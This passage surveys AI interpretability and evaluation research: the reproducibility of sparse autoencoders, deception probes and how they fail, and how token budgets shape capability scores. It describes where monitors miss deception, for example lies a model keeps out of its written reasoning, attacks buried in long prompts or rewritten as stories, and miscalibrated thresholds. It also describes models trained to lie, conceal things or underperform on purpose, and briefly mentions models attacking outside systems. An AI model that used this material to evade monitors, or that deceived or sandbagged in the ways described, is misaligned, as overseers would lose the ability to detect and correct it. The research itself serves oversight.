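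Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, but with different random seeds. Because an SAE's latents come in no particular order, they used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between the two SAEs. It pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs produced the same pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared.

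The low overlap was not mainly due to the pairing method, since matching each latent to its nearest neighbour gave almost the same fraction in a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Width explains part of it, because overlap fell as the number of latents rose. Pythia-160M SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42% of their features. The type of SAE also matters. The Llama SAEs used TopK, while SAEs of an older type, trained with a sparsity penalty, overlapped more. Earlier studies of small SAEs of that older type on GPT-2 had reported over 90% overlap. In the preprint of the same work, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trace the problem to the loss function, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions, though they had expected these solutions to have more in common.

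The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and whose explanation scored 0.865. The most similar latent under another seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to stray characters within longer words.

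Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection did, and they suspect this is why another team could match latents between neighbouring layers. An auditor who compares two SAEs from such a collection may mistake the effect of the shared seed for confirmation.

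### Which latents recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that fail to recur matter less than their number suggests. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, varying only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but these SAEs were much narrower, the model was smaller and the test did not also require the encoders to match.

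Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In this set-up, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. To compare the usefulness of the two groups, the researchers deleted latents from the SAE's copy of GPT-2's activations, put the damaged copy back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse its predictions became. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both the copy's accuracy and GPT-2's predictions.

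The unstable latents also responded to shallower patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and 11% of the stable latents' labels, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone. The Supreme Court latent is consistent with this, since it is easy to describe but narrow.

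These results for GPT-2 show that stability depends on the type of SAE and on sparsity. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
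| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

A developer who tunes a TopK SAE to copy activations as accurately as possible will therefore get a less reproducible dictionary. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, avoids much of this loss of reproducibility. Longer training does not remove the problem, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling latents from many SAEs, keeping the ones that recurred most often and briefly retraining the result. The resulting dictionary was more stable and copied activations about as well as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

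Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest that the instability arises because SAEs trained with different seeds can describe the same region with different latents. In the same way, two people can describe every place on a map with different pairs of axes, one using north and east and the other using the diagonals. The researchers trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every SAE, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, individual unstable latents did not recur, but together they covered much the same region under every seed. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

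The region in GPT-2 still has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions. This is far too large to identify any particular concept, which limits how useful the result is to an auditor.

A more important limitation of the deletion test is that it measures average effects on ordinary web text. A feature for deceiving an evaluator might be active in very few passages of that text and hardly affect the average prediction, yet matter greatly when it is active. The test therefore cannot show that such a feature would be stable.

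What an SAE learns also depends on the text it is trained on. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each SAE on a billion tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Training favors a latent only if it reduces reconstruction error on such text, so a concept that rarely occurs there may not get one. They also cite Cho and colleagues, who argue that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model, and that SAEs agree better across seeds if they are trained on text the model wrote.

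Stability is more informative as a check for false positives. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of cut-offs, but many of the automatic labels still scored highly. The version of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, therefore recommends using stability as a filter and as a check against such false positives.

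### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE could be reproducible and still be no better than a tool that needs less training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with ones that kept some parts at their random starting values throughout training. One comparison used sparse probing, which looks for the single latent that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. The partly random SAEs came within 0.001 to 0.07 of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. They also did about as well on causal editing, in which researchers alter the latents to change what the model does. SAEs with random decoder directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

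These results cast doubt on the tests as much as on SAEs. If random directions pass, a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model uses. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds would expose a random decoder, because random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7.

Sparse probing scores are also low in absolute terms, even though the evaluator knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran the test on a standard TopK SAE as part of SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests, the best single latent for each property was right 65.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Their more stable SAE reached 67.3%.

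Researchers can study a model's own neurons without training a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than keyword search, and they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern models are understandable without a separate dictionary. If so, researchers could avoid choosing a width or a seed.

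The largest interpretability teams have moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks, the goal that made SAEs attractive. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* records a post that year from Google DeepMind's team, whose title reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and a lower priority for SAE research. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith, 2025) described the team's shift to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team lead Neel Nanda said that the team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and pointed to an Anthropic audit in which a simple difference between activations had worked.

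Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models reason more without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internals more urgent. Another is that the company has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on outside systems, and wants to know what the models were representing when they acted.

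In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and introduced a new variant. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had observed that SAEs and similar tools "don't speak for themselves" and presented an alternative that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the descriptions became more informative during training and helped in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The method removes the need to label latents, but its results still need outside checks because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions.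 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What "no deception feature found" is worth

Suppose an auditor trains one SAE on a middle layer of a model, searches the feature labels, runs some deceptive transcripts through it and reports that there is no deception feature. The model might still represent deception, and any of the following choices could have hidden it.

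| Choice | How the search could miss deception |
|---|---|
| Narrow SAE | The dictionary has no latent for it |
| Wide SAE | It has split into narrow latents, perhaps for false promises or concealed errors |
| Few active latents | Specific latents have absorbed the cases that matter, and the general latent is silent on them |
| Many active latents | More of the dictionary depends on the seed |
| Seed | Another run would have produced the latent |
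| Training text | Deception was too rare to earn a latent |
| Layer | The model represents it earlier or later |
| Labelling | The label describes the wording of the examples, such as formal apologies |

The usual diagnostics would not reveal any of this, because the training loss would settle, the copy would be accurate and most of the labels would be plausible. The auditor also cannot tune a single SAE to avoid every problem. Narrowing it reduces splitting but omits more features, and lowering k makes the seed matter less but makes absorption worse. Even the most accurate copies in the table for GPT-2 left out almost 10% of the variation in the model's activations, which could include part of a feature.

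Training with more seeds helps with one of these problems. If a deception latent appears in one run out of four, like the features confined to a plane in the artificial data, ten independent runs will all miss it about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If it appears in one run out of twenty, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time, and the auditor needs 59 runs to bring this below 5%. More seeds won't reveal what the auditor misses because every run uses the same width, sparsity, text and labelling model.

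A positive finding is easier to check. The auditor can suppress the latent to see whether the model becomes more honest, or test it on new transcripts. A null finding leaves nothing to manipulate, so its value depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the feature was there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has such a feature, and s the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after a null result is

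p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 10%, finding nothing reduces the probability to 0.6% when the search succeeds 95% of the time, but only to 8.6% when it succeeds 15% of the time.

An auditor who reports a null finding should therefore estimate s, which an SAE does not provide. One way is to train several reference models to deceive in known ways, run the same search on each and count how often it succeeds. This estimate may be too high, since deliberately trained deception may be easier to find than deception that arose on its own. Once the auditor has collected examples of deception, they also have less reason to search a dictionary, because a probe can learn from the examples directly.

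## Training data, layer and threshold in probes

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, gives each activation a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation at one layer for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until examples with the property score high and examples without it score low. The evaluator then sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model has already computed h.

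### The examples define the property

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known deception probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a probe. The researcher inserts simple statements of fact into a conversation as if the model had written them. Each statement appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is identical both times, the probe has to rely on the instruction's effect on the activations. The researcher also drops the last five tokens of each statement to keep the probe from learning whether the statement turns out to be true.

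Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on harder cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test, and reported AUROCs above 0.96. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

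Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten data sets. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. A figure below 0.5 means that honest responses tended to get higher deception scores than lies. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whom an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

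They also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each setting explained.

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Statements of fact | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the range of options tested. Natarajan and colleagues tried only three layers of Gemma, so a wider search might have given the choice of layer a larger share.

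The training data therefore determine what a probe measures. A probe trained on instructed lying measures how closely a response resembles instructed lying, and the responses of a model that misleads people without being told to may not resemble it. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on part of each data set and tested them on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets, so the activations usually did distinguish honest from deceptive responses, but not in the way the standard probe had learned.

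Instructions aimed at a specific kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, worked better. Picking the best of these for each data set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues picked them after seeing the results, which inflates the improvement, so they also split each data set in half. The best instruction on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. A developer who knows which kind of deception to expect can therefore improve a probe by training it for that kind.

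Training examples can also differ in ways the researcher did not intend. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about one subject, such as geography, and the probe perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

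### Instructed lies and trained lies

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compares lies that a prompt requested with lies that a model was trained to tell. For the trained lies, the researchers built 13 reference models with hidden behaviours. One assumed every user was female. It used feminine grammar when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

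They tested a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's design and a new one that reads the model's activation at its yes or no answer when it is asked whether it lied. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses not flagged, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
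|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's design | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up question | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Cooney and colleagues then prompted an ordinary model to behave like the gender models. The first probe did no better than guessing even on these instructed lies, so it seems unable to detect this sort of lie whether a model is prompted or trained to tell it. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training itself caused its worse performance on the trained versions. Kretschmar and colleagues had found similar weaknesses using Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of instructed and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors performed near chance in many of its settings.

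Four months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of these reference models, where the follow-up probe had scored 0.75. They trained on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model contradicts information from earlier in the conversation. Their probe was a small neural network that read six layers and every token of the final exchange. When they trained linear probes on single layers with the same data, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers, so with the worst of those layers the better training data would have brought no improvement.

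The two studies differ in other ways, including the training data, the test questions and some of the underlying models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues have not separated the effects of these differences. Still, much of the apparent difficulty of detecting trained lies came from the design of the earlier probe. A developer who relied on the June results would have underestimated what probes can do.

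### Doubtful labels

All of these figures depend on the labels being correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model may give a false answer by reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may respond to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything.

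The model may also be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent, and the President asks it whether a facility's documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Its false assurance still counts as dishonest under MASK's rules. Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Gemini's false statements about its identity may therefore have been sincere.

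Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for statements the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this, but they still had to establish what the model believed. Their main test included a reference model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, and their probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on its denials. They argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming, in which case its denials were not lies. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when an example of the behaviour appeared earlier in the conversation, which supports their interpretation. They added such examples for all eight reference models in that test, not only the one with the disappointing result.

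Cooney and colleagues audited one part of Liars' Bench, in which a model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after being told that the right answer would help build a weapon. Their automated checker disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies. The checker also makes mistakes, but if it was right each time, some of these responses may have been correct answers, and a perfect lie detector would be scored as missing them.

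Cooney and colleagues point out that confirming what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar filter. Both groups' tests therefore contain only lies that at least one method can already catch. Lies from a model that keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning would be missing from the data, and nobody knows how well either probe would detect them.

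### Layer and pooling

A poor choice of layer may not show up until a probe is used on data unlike its training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that estimate how uncertain a model is. Most layers did about equally well on data similar to the training data. On less familiar data, the early and final layers became much worse, while the middle layers held up better. Researchers still often use the final layer, and testing on familiar data would not reveal the problem.

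The evaluator also has to combine the scores of all the tokens in a text into one score, usually by averaging them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that averaging can fail badly. They built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, in which the request appeared among up to a million tokens of computer code.

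| Pooling method | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score 5, and harmless tokens each score −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average score is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe's operator gets no sign of this failure, because the probe raises few false alarms and the operator never sees the attacks it misses.

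Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long text more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would raise an alarm. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested raised an alarm on 82% of long harmless prompts. They selected the probe in the last row of the table for further experiments. It is a compromise that uses short windows and learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

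Training on long prompts also helps. It cut the share of long attacks that another probe missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Other changes to the inputs also caused problems. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses to monitor Gemini.

They also trained each probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set. At the median, this lowered the test error by 0.003, while the best design's error was 0.039 lower than that of a simple average. For these probes, the choice of design matters much more than the choice of seed.

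### Regularisation and control tasks

An activation typically has thousands of entries, so many choices of the weights w fit a small training set perfectly. Regularisation narrows them down, usually by adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Too little regularisation lets the probe memorise its examples, and too much can stop it from learning the property.

Linguists and computer scientists were using probes to study grammar in language models before deception probes existed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe had found grammar in the model or had learned it from the probe's own training examples. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes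 again. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, restricted to 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

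The three probes are equally good if judged by accuracy alone. But the unrestricted network could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably help. The layer that looked best also depended on whether the probe was judged by accuracy or selectivity. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

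Later researchers questioned the comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control rewards pure memorisation, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same random label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although another test by the same researchers had indicated the opposite. They attribute the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed to predict random labels. But each random label depends only on the word, so an activation that identifies the word contains that information.

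Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to particular shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Early activations succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The researchers therefore trained control probes with labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes achieved higher AUROCs, by 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for another, so they had learned more than position.

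*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely represents the property. That goes too far, because an ordinary control task would not catch a flaw like the one in *Rift*. A probe that recognises only the fiction game would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would look highly selective. To find the flaw, a researcher has to suspect the prompt and test the probe on lies produced with a different prompt.

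### The alarm threshold

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and one response in 10,000 is deceptive. A million responses then include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe catches 95. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

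where p is the share of responses that are deceptive, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses. On such a test, 99% of this probe's alarms would be real.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more deception. The next table shows this trade-off, assuming that honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width.

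| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms per million responses | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 100 | 37% |

The AUROC is 0.998 in every row because it does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, so it includes thresholds nobody would use. If deception is rare, only the part of the curve with a very low false-alarm rate matters, and two probes with the same AUROC can differ greatly there.

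Cooney and colleagues' two probes both had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, but their balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65. The researchers had set both thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If that rate held in the test, the first probe would have caught about 5% of the lies and the second about 31%.

Choosing a target false-alarm rate means weighing false alarms against missed deception, but setting the threshold to meet that target is a technical step that skilled researchers can get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the published code and the described method. The method was to average the scores within each response, then find the threshold that 1% of honest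 responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the responses. With the threshold corrected, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The same probe can catch less only if the threshold is higher, so the original threshold must have allowed more than 1% false alarms. The correction would not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

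A threshold set correctly on one dataset can still be wrong for new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of the honest responses in their own dataset, then applied it to models that had changed an answer after seeing a hint. On most of the larger models, their main probe flagged between 0% and 7% of honest responses. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, their two most complex probes flagged between 20% and 97%. An evaluator can detect this problem by checking the threshold on honest responses from the setting where the probe will run, which is much easier than collecting examples of deception.

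Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm counted ten times as much as a missed attack if the request was ordinary, but less than half as much if it was a legitimate question about cybersecurity. Another developer could reasonably choose different weights and report different error rates for the same probe.

They also eased the trade-off by passing uncertain cases to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, and used the language model for only about 8% of prompts. In the example above, suppose a second monitor with the same error rates reviewed every alarm and made its mistakes independently. It would confirm 90 of the 95 real alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, raising the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 47%. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because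 a monitor is more likely to misclassify text that another monitor has misclassified.

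## Elicitation effort in capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding security flaws or finishing a day's programming without help. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Most of the settings in the previous sections can push an estimate either up or down, but a badly chosen setting in a capability evaluation usually lowers the score. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

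### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task can do the task. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had unclear instructions, no way to run code or too little time. If S(h) is the model's score with set-up h, and C is its score with the best set-up that anyone might use, then

S(h) ≤ C

for every set-up the evaluator tries. A better set-up brings S(h) closer to C, but the score doesn't show how much of the gap remains.

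Luck aside, a model's evaluation score is a lower bound on its capability only if its successes are genuine. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that a model can score too highly by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or because it saw the answers in training. Evaluators have to remove such successes before interpreting the score this way.

The easiest way to raise a score is usually better prompting, such as explaining the task more clearly or telling the model to check its work. Tools also help. With a terminal, for example, the model can run programs to test whether an idea works. Prompts and tools are both part of the harness, which also includes the memory and control code around the model. On long tasks, the memory and control code can decide the result. OpenAI gives the example of a harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed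 actions, which may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

Some current models can read only about 200,000 tokens of text at once. When a run approaches this limit, a harness that uses context compaction replaces the earlier part with a summary that the model writes. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on the simulated networks OpenAI uses to test hacking ability, so testing it without compaction would have understated that ability.

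The token budget limits how long the model can work. Budgets run into the millions because the model rereads its recent history before each action, and evaluators usually count the reread tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues equate 250 turns with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. They also cite studies in which longer runs made models do worse, and they limited the reasoning before each action to 16,000 tokens because accuracy on one benchmark reportedly peaks there.

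Fine-tuning is the most extensive form of elicitation because it changes the model itself. The evaluator trains the model further on examples of the task, which can teach it the expected format, stop it from refusing, or make it use more of its ability. This requires good examples, which are often scarce for dangerous tasks.

### The AISI study of token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness throughout. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. Two of the benchmarks test software work and one tests advanced mathematics. The other two are Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote.

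Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, the harness reported after each answer whether it was right or, on HealthBench, gave it a score. In the other five, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit more than one answer, and the best one counted. A run ended when the tokens ran out, when the model repeated itself three times or, in the runs with feedback, when it got the task right.

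| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest typical budget in tokens | Budget in this study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

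The gain on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and with only 12 tasks, each task is worth more than 8 points. Gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, were small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. Published TerminalBench evaluations have used from about 930,000 to 7.3 million tokens, so the size of the gain depends on which budget is treated as typical.

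HealthBench is the case where extra tokens did not help. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and every run without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer rather than because it ran out of tokens. Letting the model submit several answers raised the share of runs with an above-median answer by 14 percentage points, but 90% of this gain came within three answers, which can fit into a small budget. The models also often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who saw only the last answer would have gained less.

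AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. The models had no tools for either HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam, yet their gain on Humanity's Last Exam was large even in the runs without feedback (8.3 points), so a lack of tools cannot fully explain the smaller gain on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues also consider that the models may have reached the limit of their medical knowledge, that the grading model may not reward further improvement, and that the harness may not suit the task.

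Hacking tests showed the clearest benefit from larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 short security exercises, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. The models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about six of the exercises (8%). All ten were still improving at the largest budget, so even their scores at 50 million tokens are only a lower bound on their ability.

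The criterion for "still improving" is strict, however. A curve counts as flat only if its slope at the end is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as rising if the last doubling adds more than 0.3 points. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, two more successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to pass that threshold. The result rules out a firm ceiling for any of the ten models, but it doesn't imply that large gains remain for all of them.

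AISI also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best models on these exercises from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had previously estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the same were true over the whole period, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. The trend is based on few models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a government that planned around the slower rate could be unprepared within a year.

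### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI compared the human time for 289 tasks in hacking and software engineering with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. The tokens rose roughly as the human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length of a task raises the tokens needed by 62% to 100%. As a rough guide, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. (These round numbers rise faster than the fitted powers imply, so they are only orders of magnitude.)

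Suppose a model needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. Four successive models could each handle tasks up to a certain length with unlimited tokens, and an evaluator measures the longest task each can finish.

| Model | Unlimited tokens | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Second | 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |
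| Third | 16 hours | 2.5 hours | 16 hours |
| Newest | 64 hours | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |

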